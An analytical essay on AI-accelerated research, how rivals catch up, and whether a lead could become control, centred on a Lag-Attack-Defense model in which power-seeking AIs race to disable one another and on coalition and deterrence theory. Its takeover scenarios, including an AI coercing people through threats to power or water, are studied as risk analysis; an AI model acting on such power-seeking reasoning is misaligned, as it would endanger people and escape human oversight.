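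Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect on their own work. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling. The gap may be partly because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed what happens when work other than coding is a bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes this instantaneous, output can at most double, because the other half still takes as long as before. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

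Given these findings, Anthropic can probably no longer say that AI has not doubled its pace. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company, in the documents for its planned stock market listing, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

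A doubling of pace does not show that research has begun to amplify itself in Burtsev's sense. Even in the scenario where R stays below 1 throughout, feedback from AI brings AGI forward by 2.7 years. To tell whether R is above 1, METR would need to know if each improvement in AI raises research productivity faster than it uses up the easier discoveries. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks, which makes continued acceleration more likely, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

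It is also unclear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a laboratory moving 1.9 times as fast would gain 28.5 points in a year, while one moving 1.4 times as fast would gain 21. If they started level, the first would then be 7.5 points ahead, about as far as closed models were ahead of open-weight ones earlier in the year. But Bot Mutiny reports two other possible explanations METR gave for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR has also not studied any of Anthropic's rivals from the inside, and they may be accelerating too.

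### What public releases leave out

A growing lead might not show up in the public record, because laboratories use their best models before they sell them. The acceleration METR found came partly from three unreleased models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

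This affects the lags that Epoch measures. If the best closed laboratory has a model three months ahead of anything it sells, and open-weight developers release theirs immediately, a public lag of four months is really a lag of seven. If those developers also hold models back for three months, the real lag is still four. Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone which case is closer to the truth.

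A lead kept private is also more useful for research than for earning money. A laboratory can immediately use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and rivals can learn little from a system they cannot use. But laboratories pay for their computers partly by selling access to their models, so holding back the best one for long could be expensive. The rapid releases of November 2026 suggest that competition still pushes laboratories to sell their models soon after finishing them.

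### How rivals catch up

Published research used to be the easiest way to learn from a leader, but it is becoming less useful. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, saying that publishing exactly what was driving the company's speed-up could show others how to go faster. Commercial interest and concern about safety both give a leader reasons for secrecy, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more.

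Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite this as one reason catching up may be easier than staying ahead. It is difficult for a company to sell useful answers without also helping competitors who train on them. In October 2026, thezvi's *AI #190* described the effort to stop "massive fraudulent distillation" as a continuing fight.

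Rivals can only distil a model they can use, so a leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, or limit it by choosing its customers. According to TecAdmin, for example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to verified organisations. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has restricted its most capable security model in a similar way. These limits mainly address misuse, but they also reduce the number of people who could collect outputs for a competitor.

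Theft could close a gap much faster. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for its training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally operate at level two or three, and moving to four or five would take them much longer than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that competitors might always be able to catch up by stealing the weights, if they are skilled enough to use and improve the model.

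A laboratory that stole a model would also need computers to run it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory that stole an American model might match its answers but run far fewer copies of it for research. If the laboratory then improved more slowly, it would fall behind again and have to steal the next model too.

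Kokotajlo replies that leaks would dry up once AIs had replaced human researchers. Today a scientist who changes jobs takes years of experience with them, and a spy needs only one careless or disloyal employee. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI caught an employee planting a bug, according to thezvi. As Bostrom had also argued, competitors could not hire the AIs away, and a laboratory with only a few human staff could watch them much more closely.

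This is a good argument about leaks that depend on people, but not about every kind of copying. Customers could still collect a model's outputs, and the weights would become more valuable to steal. A thief today doesn't get the researchers who know how to improve the model, but would if AIs did the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI might also provide the expertise needed to run a stolen model. Automation could therefore replace many small leaks with a few large thefts, and the leader's advantage would depend mostly on its computer security.

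Secrecy can also hurt the leader. If laboratory A in the balanced two-laboratory case stops sharing its gains but still learns from B, K becomes [0.8, 0.3; 0, 0.8], and its largest eigenvalue drops from 1.10 to 0.8. The effects of each discovery then fade at both laboratories, because B no longer improves on A's discoveries and passes some of the gains back. In the lopsided case, secrecy cuts B off from A's discoveries and A loses almost nothing, since the eigenvalue falls only from about 1.105 to 1.10.

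Whether Kokotajlo's leader could keep its lead after cutting itself off therefore depends on how much of its progress it makes alone. Anthropic's redactions show that it thinks its methods are worth hiding, but its researchers still use ideas and software from the rest of the field. People still direct Anthropic's research, so the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo described has yet to be tested.

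## Whether a lead can be turned into control

A laboratory could stay ahead in research for years without gaining any power over its rivals. To gain control, the laboratory or its AI would have to use the lead before those rivals were ready to resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between an attacker and a defender. Their paper is a draft written for a Center for AI Safety fellowship that Rutgers University, Kirk-Giannini's employer, dates to 2023.

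### A race between attack and defence

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has two power-seeking AIs. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the follower prepares a defence that would stop any attack. The outcome depends on who finishes first. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence.
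- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs to plan and put up its defence.

The leader can attack at TT + AT, counting from the start of its own takeoff. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if

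TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

Suppose a follower is 15 days behind the leader, the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the follower needs 3 days to prepare a defence. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the defence is ready on day 118 and the attack on day 130. If takeoff lasts only 10 days, the defence is ready on day 28 and the attack on day 40. In both cases, the follower is ready 12 days before the attack.

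Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this conflicts with Bostrom's timetable, in which a burst of progress at the end of the takeoff makes a six-month lead decisive. Their result depends on both AIs having the same takeoff time. If the follower's takeoff lasted 120 days instead of 100, perhaps because its developers spent longer on safety, its defence would not be ready until day 138 and the leader would win. The kind of takeoff may also affect the other times in the model. An AI that became superintelligent before anyone let it act freely would probably plan both attacks and defences faster.

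The formula favours the leader. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag at all is enough for it to win.

### Putting in numbers

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the times as uncertain. In one version, each time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). They give two examples.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that the leader wins |
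|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

The leader wins if its margin, LT + DT − AT, is positive. In the first example the margin averages 57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so it is practically never negative. In the second it averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the leader wins only when the margin is more than 2.7 standard deviations above its average, about three times in a thousand.

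The second result is so lopsided partly because the standard deviations are small. If they were half the mean (7.5 for lag and 15 for attack time), the leader's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 24%. Given how little anyone knows about such attacks, the wider spread seems more reasonable.

The other version needs only the probability of each possible order of the three times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack.

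| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | It depends |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | It depends |

The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. This is true in four rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.92. In the last two rows the attack takes longest, but the leader still wins if the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time. With an attack time of 10, for example, the leader loses if the lag is 4 and the defence time is 3, but wins if they are 6 and 5. We can't tell from the order alone which case applies, so the leader's probability of winning is somewhere between 0.92 and 1.

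Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both the lag and the defence time are likely to exceed the attack time. Their argument about defence time relies on research suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when neither side has invested much. They expect the lag to shrink as more projects compete and to grow if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps. Present leads of a few months would be long compared with an attack that took days, but permanently disabling a major rival might take much longer.

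### Whether the leader would attack

In the basic model the leader always attacks. A more realistic leader would compare the value of winning, the value of failing and the value of leaving its rival alone. If p is its chance of victory, it gains by attacking when

p × (gain from victory) > (1 − p) × (loss from failure)

with both measured against not attacking. At p = 0.92, failure would have to cost more than 11.5 times as much as victory would gain before the leader held back. If a failed attack cost nothing, any chance of success would be enough.

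The follower has an easier choice, because it loses everything if it is attacked while undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty, such as lost trade or retaliation. They think little changes if either AI can choose to attack or defend. A follower's attack succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, and the follower would be exposed to the leader's attack while preparing its own. They also think the leader would rarely choose to defend, since a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. That claim about failed attacks is hard to accept if the rival, or the government behind it, can retaliate.

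The situation changes more when neither AI knows which of them is ahead. If an AI can win only when it is ahead, and thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, it can expect at most a 50% chance of winning. It must also consider that a rival may already have launched an attack, which makes defence more valuable. Laboratories that keep their best models private may create this uncertainty unintentionally.

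Extra rivals also make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat every one and spread its resources over more targets. A leader with a 92% chance of beating each of ten rivals would beat all ten only 43% of the time if the results were independent. But if all ten ran the same flawed software, one attack might work on all of them, and the chance of beating all ten would stay near 92%.

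Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several systems would be safer for humanity than one, so they would like to make failed attacks worse for the attacker and keep each AI uncertain about its position. They are less sure about encouraging more projects to build such AIs. More projects would shorten the lags, but would also make dangerous systems harder to prevent or to catch before they act.

### No bargaining, one attack, one defence

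War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so both can usually do better by making a deal. The model rules out such deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by citing two exceptions described by the political scientist James Fearon. Rivals may fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. For example, if a follower gave up a third of its computers in return for peace, the leader would be stronger and still have as much to gain from attacking, so the deal would do little to protect the follower.

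This is a strong argument if the AIs have no way to make binding promises. They might have better ways than states do, for instance if each could inspect the other's code. Trade could also make peace worth keeping, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this would favour a multipolar outcome. If two AIs made an agreement that neither could ever break, they might in effect become one decision-maker, much like Bostrom's singleton.

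The model also allows only one round. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) treats war as a sequence of battles, with opportunities to settle throughout. It starts from a standard explanation of war, in which power shifts so quickly that a rising state's promises are no longer believable and its declining opponent attacks first. An AI falling further behind would have the same motive to attack first. But in the example with a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, the lagging AI's attack would work only if the leader needed more than 45 days to defend itself.

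The third assumption, that a finished defence stops every attack, is too optimistic. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 1,000 independent attempts. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the risk of a breach is especially sensitive to how fast attackers get past defences compared with how fast defenders detect the attackers. Defenders who lose some of their speed advantage have to add defences in proportion.

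AI may not speed up attackers as much as expected. Software already scans networks automatically, and email scammers still have to wait for somebody to open the message. Defenders can also slow attacks down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of file transfers or locking accounts. Even successful attacks are rarely final, since a company that loses its network to an intruder can usually rebuild it.

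### Replacing the all-or-nothing rule

Economists who study conflict often use a contest function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. A common one is

chance that side 1 wins = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m, the decisiveness, measures how much an advantage in effort counts.

| Advantage in effort | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
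| 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

As m increases, the function gets closer to a rule under which the stronger side always wins. When m is low, even a large advantage leaves a real risk of failure, which affects whether a leader should attack. If a leader has a 2 to 1 advantage and m = 1, its odds of winning are 2 to 1, so it should hold back if it would lose more than twice as much by failing as it would gain by winning. When m = 4, its odds are 16 to 1, so it should hold back only if it would lose more than 16 times as much.

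Once the outcome depends on relative strength, the speed of takeoff matters again, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. If the leader is four months ahead and fighting ability doubles every four months, its advantage is 2 to 1. If fighting ability doubles every month, the same lead gives it a 16 to 1 advantage, and at m = 1 its chance of winning rises from 67% to 94%. This restores much of Bostrom's argument.

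They also mention a version in which the difference between the two efforts matters instead of the ratio:

chance that side 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(F1 − F2)))

With k = 0.1, a side with 20 units beats one with 10 about 73% of the time. If both double, to 40 and 20, the stronger side's chance rises to 88%, whereas under the first formula it would not change. So even if two laboratories grow at the same percentage rate, the follower could become steadily easier to defeat. Nobody has the data to tell which formula or value of m would fit a conflict between advanced AIs.

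### When a balance lasts

Both sides may survive a single contest, but the winner can use its gains in the next one. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied anarchy, by which he meant rivals competing for resources with no authority above them. He found that it can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

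A simplified example shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose two sides divide a stock of computing capacity, with one side starting with twice as much as the other, and each puts the same fraction of its share into the struggle. After every round, they divide the stock again according to the contest function.

| Round | Stronger side's share, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
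| 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 54% | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 52% | 67% | 99.6% |

Each round raises the ratio between the two sides' strengths to the power m. If m is below 1, the sides drift back towards equality, but if m is above 1, even a tiny lead grows every round. At m = 2, a side that starts 10% ahead is about 21 times as strong as the other after five rounds.

A balance that would otherwise recover can end if one side falls below Hirshleifer's minimum income. If the weaker side in the example needs 35% of the computing capacity to keep operating, its initial 33% is too little and it drops out immediately, although at m = 0.5 it would have had 41% a round later. Frontier AI is expensive enough that a laboratory could go bankrupt this way without anyone attacking it.

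Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that in Hirshleifer's full model the breakdown comes abruptly at a value of m, the decisiveness of fighting, above one. But Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken included the collective-action problem inside each group, where members would rather let others do the fighting, and found that a balance could survive even highly decisive fighting. As decisiveness rose, however, the balance became easier to upset and fewer groups could coexist.

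Human organisations have always had this problem, which may be one reason no state has conquered the world. A million copies of one model that worked together faithfully might not have it. In that case Hirshleifer's original result would be the better guide, and a balance among AIs would be more fragile than one among states with similar weapons.

### Attack and defence at larger scale

The contest functions above treat the two sides alike, but attacking and defending are different tasks. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in ground invasions and some cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

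Their cyber model is about "zero days", security holes that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has 100 holes, each side finds holes at random, and the defender fixes every one it finds. The attacker's expected number of usable holes is the number it finds times the fraction the defender misses.

| Holes the defender finds | Usable holes, equally good attacker | Usable holes, attacker with twice the effort |
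|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, the attacker and defender mostly find different holes, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them. As the last column shows, twice the effort gives the attacker 25 more holes in the middle of the process but only one more near the end. A leader in AI would therefore do best to attack while its rivals' software still had many holes.

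Invasions work in a similar way. An attacker with a small army can concentrate it where the defender's line is thin, but if both armies grow enough, the defender can hold the whole border in strength. Missiles are probably an exception. When both sides fire ten times as many, roughly ten times as many get through, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, but think they might eventually favour the defender because drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn.

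The cyber model assumes that nobody adds new security holes during the contest. In practice, defenders have to find holes faster than programmers create them. But if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same holes, which helps the defender.

A gradual shift in the balance between attack and defence could leave states worse off for a time, even if it ended up favouring defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage. If defence is much easier, a small army is enough to keep the peace. If attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be quick and comparatively cheap. In between, states have to spend heavily to deter one another.

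### Finding holes and closing them

The zero-day model also assumes that a hole is closed once the defender knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that fixing holes in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, can take years or decades, and concludes that AI often favours the attacker there. Programs that update frequently, such as the Chrome browser, are easier to protect.

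Recent evidence suggests that even these programs have a dangerous gap. When the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox, the defenders had already found the holes, but the attacker learned where to look from their repairs before users had received them. Such an attack costs little enough for small groups as well as the leading laboratory to carry out, so it makes the world less secure without bringing it closer to control by a single actor.

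Developers can try to give defenders a head start through restricted releases like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the chosen customers include people who maintain widely used software, they can look for holes before attackers have equally good tools. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a head start of H changes the leader's condition to

AT < LT + DT − H

In the case with a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the defender would need a head start of at least 57 to be ready in time. A few weeks of early access would make no difference in that case, but could easily decide a closer race. Restricted release also doesn't protect rivals from a model that its developer doesn't share with anyone.

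### From break-ins to control of the world

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, an attack means any action that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. Breaking into a rival's network does much less. The intruder might steal the weights or corrupt the next training run, but the rival would still have its buildings, staff, money and government. It could disconnect its computers and use backups to restore what it had lost.

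To suppress a rival, the leader would eventually need power in the physical world, where intelligence saves less time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a regular agent with a superintelligent one in a simulation. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. On a harder one, with many more unproductive hypotheses to test, it was 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the regular agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent needed 12 steps for the first task and 13 for the second. If developing a new weapon also took 13 steps, and each step were a month-long physical experiment, the superintelligent agent would still need more than a year.

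If slow physical work adds a year to both attack and defence time, the leader's condition, AT < LT + DT, is exactly as easy to meet as before, so slowness does not necessarily protect the defender. Delay helps those who already have what they need. Governments have armies, police and power stations today, whereas an AI that wanted its own forces would have to build them, take them over or persuade people to use them on its behalf.

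Supply chains are another obstacle. An AI that shut down every competing data centre would still depend on chips, electricity and spare parts that people make in many countries. It might be able to force people to keep working by threatening to cut off their power or water. But it would have to keep those threats credible for years while its victims looked for ways around them, and carrying them out too widely would damage its own suppliers.

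Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model for conflicts between AIs, with cybersecurity in mind, and do not claim that it covers whether a lead can be turned into control. They think that disempowering humanity would probably require something much more like a conventional war. An AI could therefore win their race against every other AI and still fail the opposition test, because people and governments could resist it. The gap between a lead and control is much smaller for a leader that already has a powerful state on its side, with an army and an industrial base. That leader may need its AI only to weaken other states' defences.

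## Whether the others would combine against a leader

A leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several acting together, as the largest of the five AI systems did in the earlier example. But that example assumed that all four rivals would fight on the same side. Each rival might prefer to let the others take the risk, and might worry about what its partners would do after they won.

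### Why weaker rivals might refuse

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) studied this problem in small groups of rulers, such as officers who share power after a coup. In their model, the stronger side always wins a fight and removes the losers permanently, and nobody can make a binding promise about what they will do afterwards.

Suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two of them can remove the third, but the stronger of the two can then remove the weaker. A refuses to join anyone, because either partner would then turn on it and win. B would join A against C, but A won't agree, and B won't join C because C would then remove it. No pair forms, so all three survive. If C has a power of 10 instead of 5, it can defeat A and B together and dominates.

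In the first case, C is the strongest but is safe from the other two, because A fears B. The same thing can happen in larger groups. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four rulers with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker rulers have 21 between them, just enough to defeat the strongest. But if they did, the ruler with 11 could then defeat the other two, who have only 10 between them. The three therefore leave the strongest ruler alone, although they would still have to defend themselves together if it attacked.

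These examples keep everyone's power fixed, but a lead in AI might grow. Suppose everyone expects C to go from 5 to 8, which is more than A and B have together. B has a strong reason to attack while it still can. A has less reason to help, since it will lose to C if it waits and to B if the two of them win. A would gain from helping only if B could make a believable promise to spare it.

### When the stronger side can lose

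Polborn and Polborn changed one assumption, letting the weaker side win some of the time. They used the same contest function as in the previous section, in which a higher decisiveness, m, makes the stronger side more likely to win. In peace, each ruler's share of the benefits is proportional to its power, so A receives 25%, B 33% and C 42%. A ruler joins an attack only if its chance of ending up with everything is higher than its share in peace.

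| Proposed attack | m | Chance that the attack succeeds | Weaker partner's chance of ending up with everything | Its share in peace | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | 2 | 66% | 24% | 25% | No |
| B and C against A | 2 | 90% | 35% | 33% | Yes |
| A and B against C | 4 | 79% | 19% | 25% | No |
| B and C against A | 4 | 99% | 29% | 33% | No |

At m = 2, a coalition forms, but it includes the leader and attacks the weakest ruler. B does slightly better by joining, even though it knows that C will probably turn on it later.

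At m = 4, nobody would agree to join an attack, but B can start one anyway. If B attacks C alone, A has to decide whether to join. If A stays out, it will have to fight the winner, probably C, and A's chance of ending up with everything is about 15%. If A joins B, its chance is 19%. A therefore joins, and B ends up with everything about 60% of the time. The others combine against the leader, although A would have preferred peace.

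Polborn and Polborn found that three-way balances are unstable for most values of m. They can be stable only when all three rulers differ greatly in power and m has an intermediate value. Three nearly equal AI powers might therefore be less stable than three unequal ones.

The main historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out of it. By 1930 he had also removed Trotsky, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. His rivals could have stopped him early on, but they never all opposed him at once.

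In this model, rulers cannot pay one another to keep the peace, and a defeated ruler loses everything. Both assumptions fit a power struggle inside a dictatorship better than relations between countries, which can trade and often survive defeat.

### A precedent against the winners

Davidson raised a similar problem as the fourth objection to his argument that a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to exclude anyone.

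If the process continued, it would leave groups of 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Someone who could not predict the later groups would have a 2% chance of getting half of everything and a 98% chance of getting almost nothing. That person's average share would still be 1%, so the danger would deter only people who dislike large risks. It would not deter an AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last, as Bostrom thought an AI might.

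In the Forethought essay, Davidson gives four replies. The members of a bloc might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might have an ideology, such as democracy, that justifies excluding outsiders but gives no smaller group a similar reason to break away. They might use AI to make promises they cannot break. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from splitting off.

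Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. Ideology seems less reliable to me than to him, because Stalin and the rivals he removed were all Communists.

 

The reply about government is stronger, but it applies only to a country that produces more than half of world output by itself, and no country does.

### What states have done

According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to combine against any state strong enough to threaten them all. Modern Europe supplied most of the early evidence, including the coalitions that defeated Napoleon. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The balance of power in world history* (2007) collects studies of other systems, including the Middle East during the rise of Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to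 1900.

In a related article that year, Wohlforth and eight co-authors found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. One power often came to dominate, and where none did, the others' efforts to combine against the strongest were rarely the main reason.

Ancient China shows how a coalition can fail. Qin was the strongest of seven large states, and the other six repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin bribed their ministers and offered some of the states separate deals, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six. Like Stalin, Qin never had to defeat all its opponents at once.

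Other scholars have turned against the theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review essay on four books in Duck of Minerva, concludes that its stronger versions are inconsistent with the evidence, though a weak version might hold. This history is good evidence that a coalition cannot be relied on to form. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI leader could conquer the world, because none of Qin's victims had nuclear weapons.

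### Alliances and trade

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, asked which networks of alliances could last. They call a network "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable to a successful attack.
- No two countries could form a new alliance that would let them, with their allies, successfully attack another country.
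- Every alliance serves a purpose, because a country that dropped one would become vulnerable.

They showed that no network meets all three conditions if countries form alliances only for military reasons. Suppose, for example, that four countries, W, X, Y and Z, are equally strong, and that attackers win only if they are stronger than the defenders. If nobody has an ally, W and X can form an alliance and defeat Y by two to one. If W is allied with X, and Y with Z, the two sides are evenly matched, but W can then form an alliance with Y, and W, X and Y can defeat Z by three to one. If all four are allied, any three can still turn on the fourth.

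Trade helps stabilize networks of alliances in two ways. Countries keep alliances for the sake of trade even when the alliances have no immediate military use, so each country has more potential defenders. An ally that attacks a trading partner also loses the trade. When their model included both effects, Jackson and Nei found many stable networks.

Their historical data fit this account. Countries averaged about 2.5 alliances each between 1816 and 1950, and about 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70% to 95%. The yearly rate of war between any two countries fell by more than 90% after 1960. Nuclear weapons and the Cold War changed relations between states over the same period, so these figures cannot show how much of the peace came from trade.

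Trade could also protect a leader in AI, because countries that relied on its AI services would lose them if they joined an attack. If the leader stopped selling those services to outgrow everyone else, as Davidson imagined, it would give up this protection just when the others had most reason to be alarmed.

A coalition would currently have trouble matching the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Even if every other country joined China, together they would have less than half as much. But some of them could do a lot of damage by withholding what they make, such as the Dutch machines that American chip supplies depend on.

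### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might not need to match the leader or form a coalition if any one of them could wreck its project. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a state saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear-age mutual assured destruction.

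The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then retaliate, while sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states would find it much harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. They could miss a real breakthrough, or attack because of one that never happened.

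More rivals make both a response to a real bid for dominance and a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose three states are watching the leader, and each independently has a 50% chance of acting against such a bid. The chance that at least one acts is about 88%. But if each also has a 5% chance per year of attacking by mistake, the leader faces about a 14% chance of an unprovoked attack every year.

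A leader might also talk its rivals out of acting. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical state whose secret project is discovered just before it succeeds. The state offers the other nuclear powers small concessions, which they accept because they underestimate the danger, and it uses the extra months to finish the project. The post notes that after a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign governments inspected it. If AI were advancing quickly, a delay of even a few months could be too long.

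### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the danger of attack as an argument against racing at all. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, especially if it could disable their nuclear weapons. They might attack American data centres or chip factories and hope to keep the war limited.

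Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security could stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give them more reason to attack.

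Past attacks on weapons programmes give the argument some support. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. But the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project in the four years when it was the only nuclear power. Iraq and Syria were much weaker than Israel, so those attacks are a poor guide to whether China would bomb data centres in the United States.

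The argument also depends on a sudden jump in military power. If AI gave its owner an advantage gradually, rivals could see it coming and would have longer to respond, but they would also be more likely to keep up by developing their own AI. They would then have less reason to risk a war.

### Whether restraint can last

People who favour racing often treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a side does better by racing only if the other races. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs with those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing.

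| What happens | A state's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Its payoff in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, both states holding back is a Nash equilibrium, because a state that started racing alone would lower its payoff from 10 to 2. Both racing is also an equilibrium, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is greater than 1/9.

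The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman put a high value on mutual restraint. If they valued it at 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why inspections could matter so much. If inspectors proved that its rival had stopped, a state in a trust dilemma could be persuaded to stop too, while a state in a prisoner's dilemma would still race.

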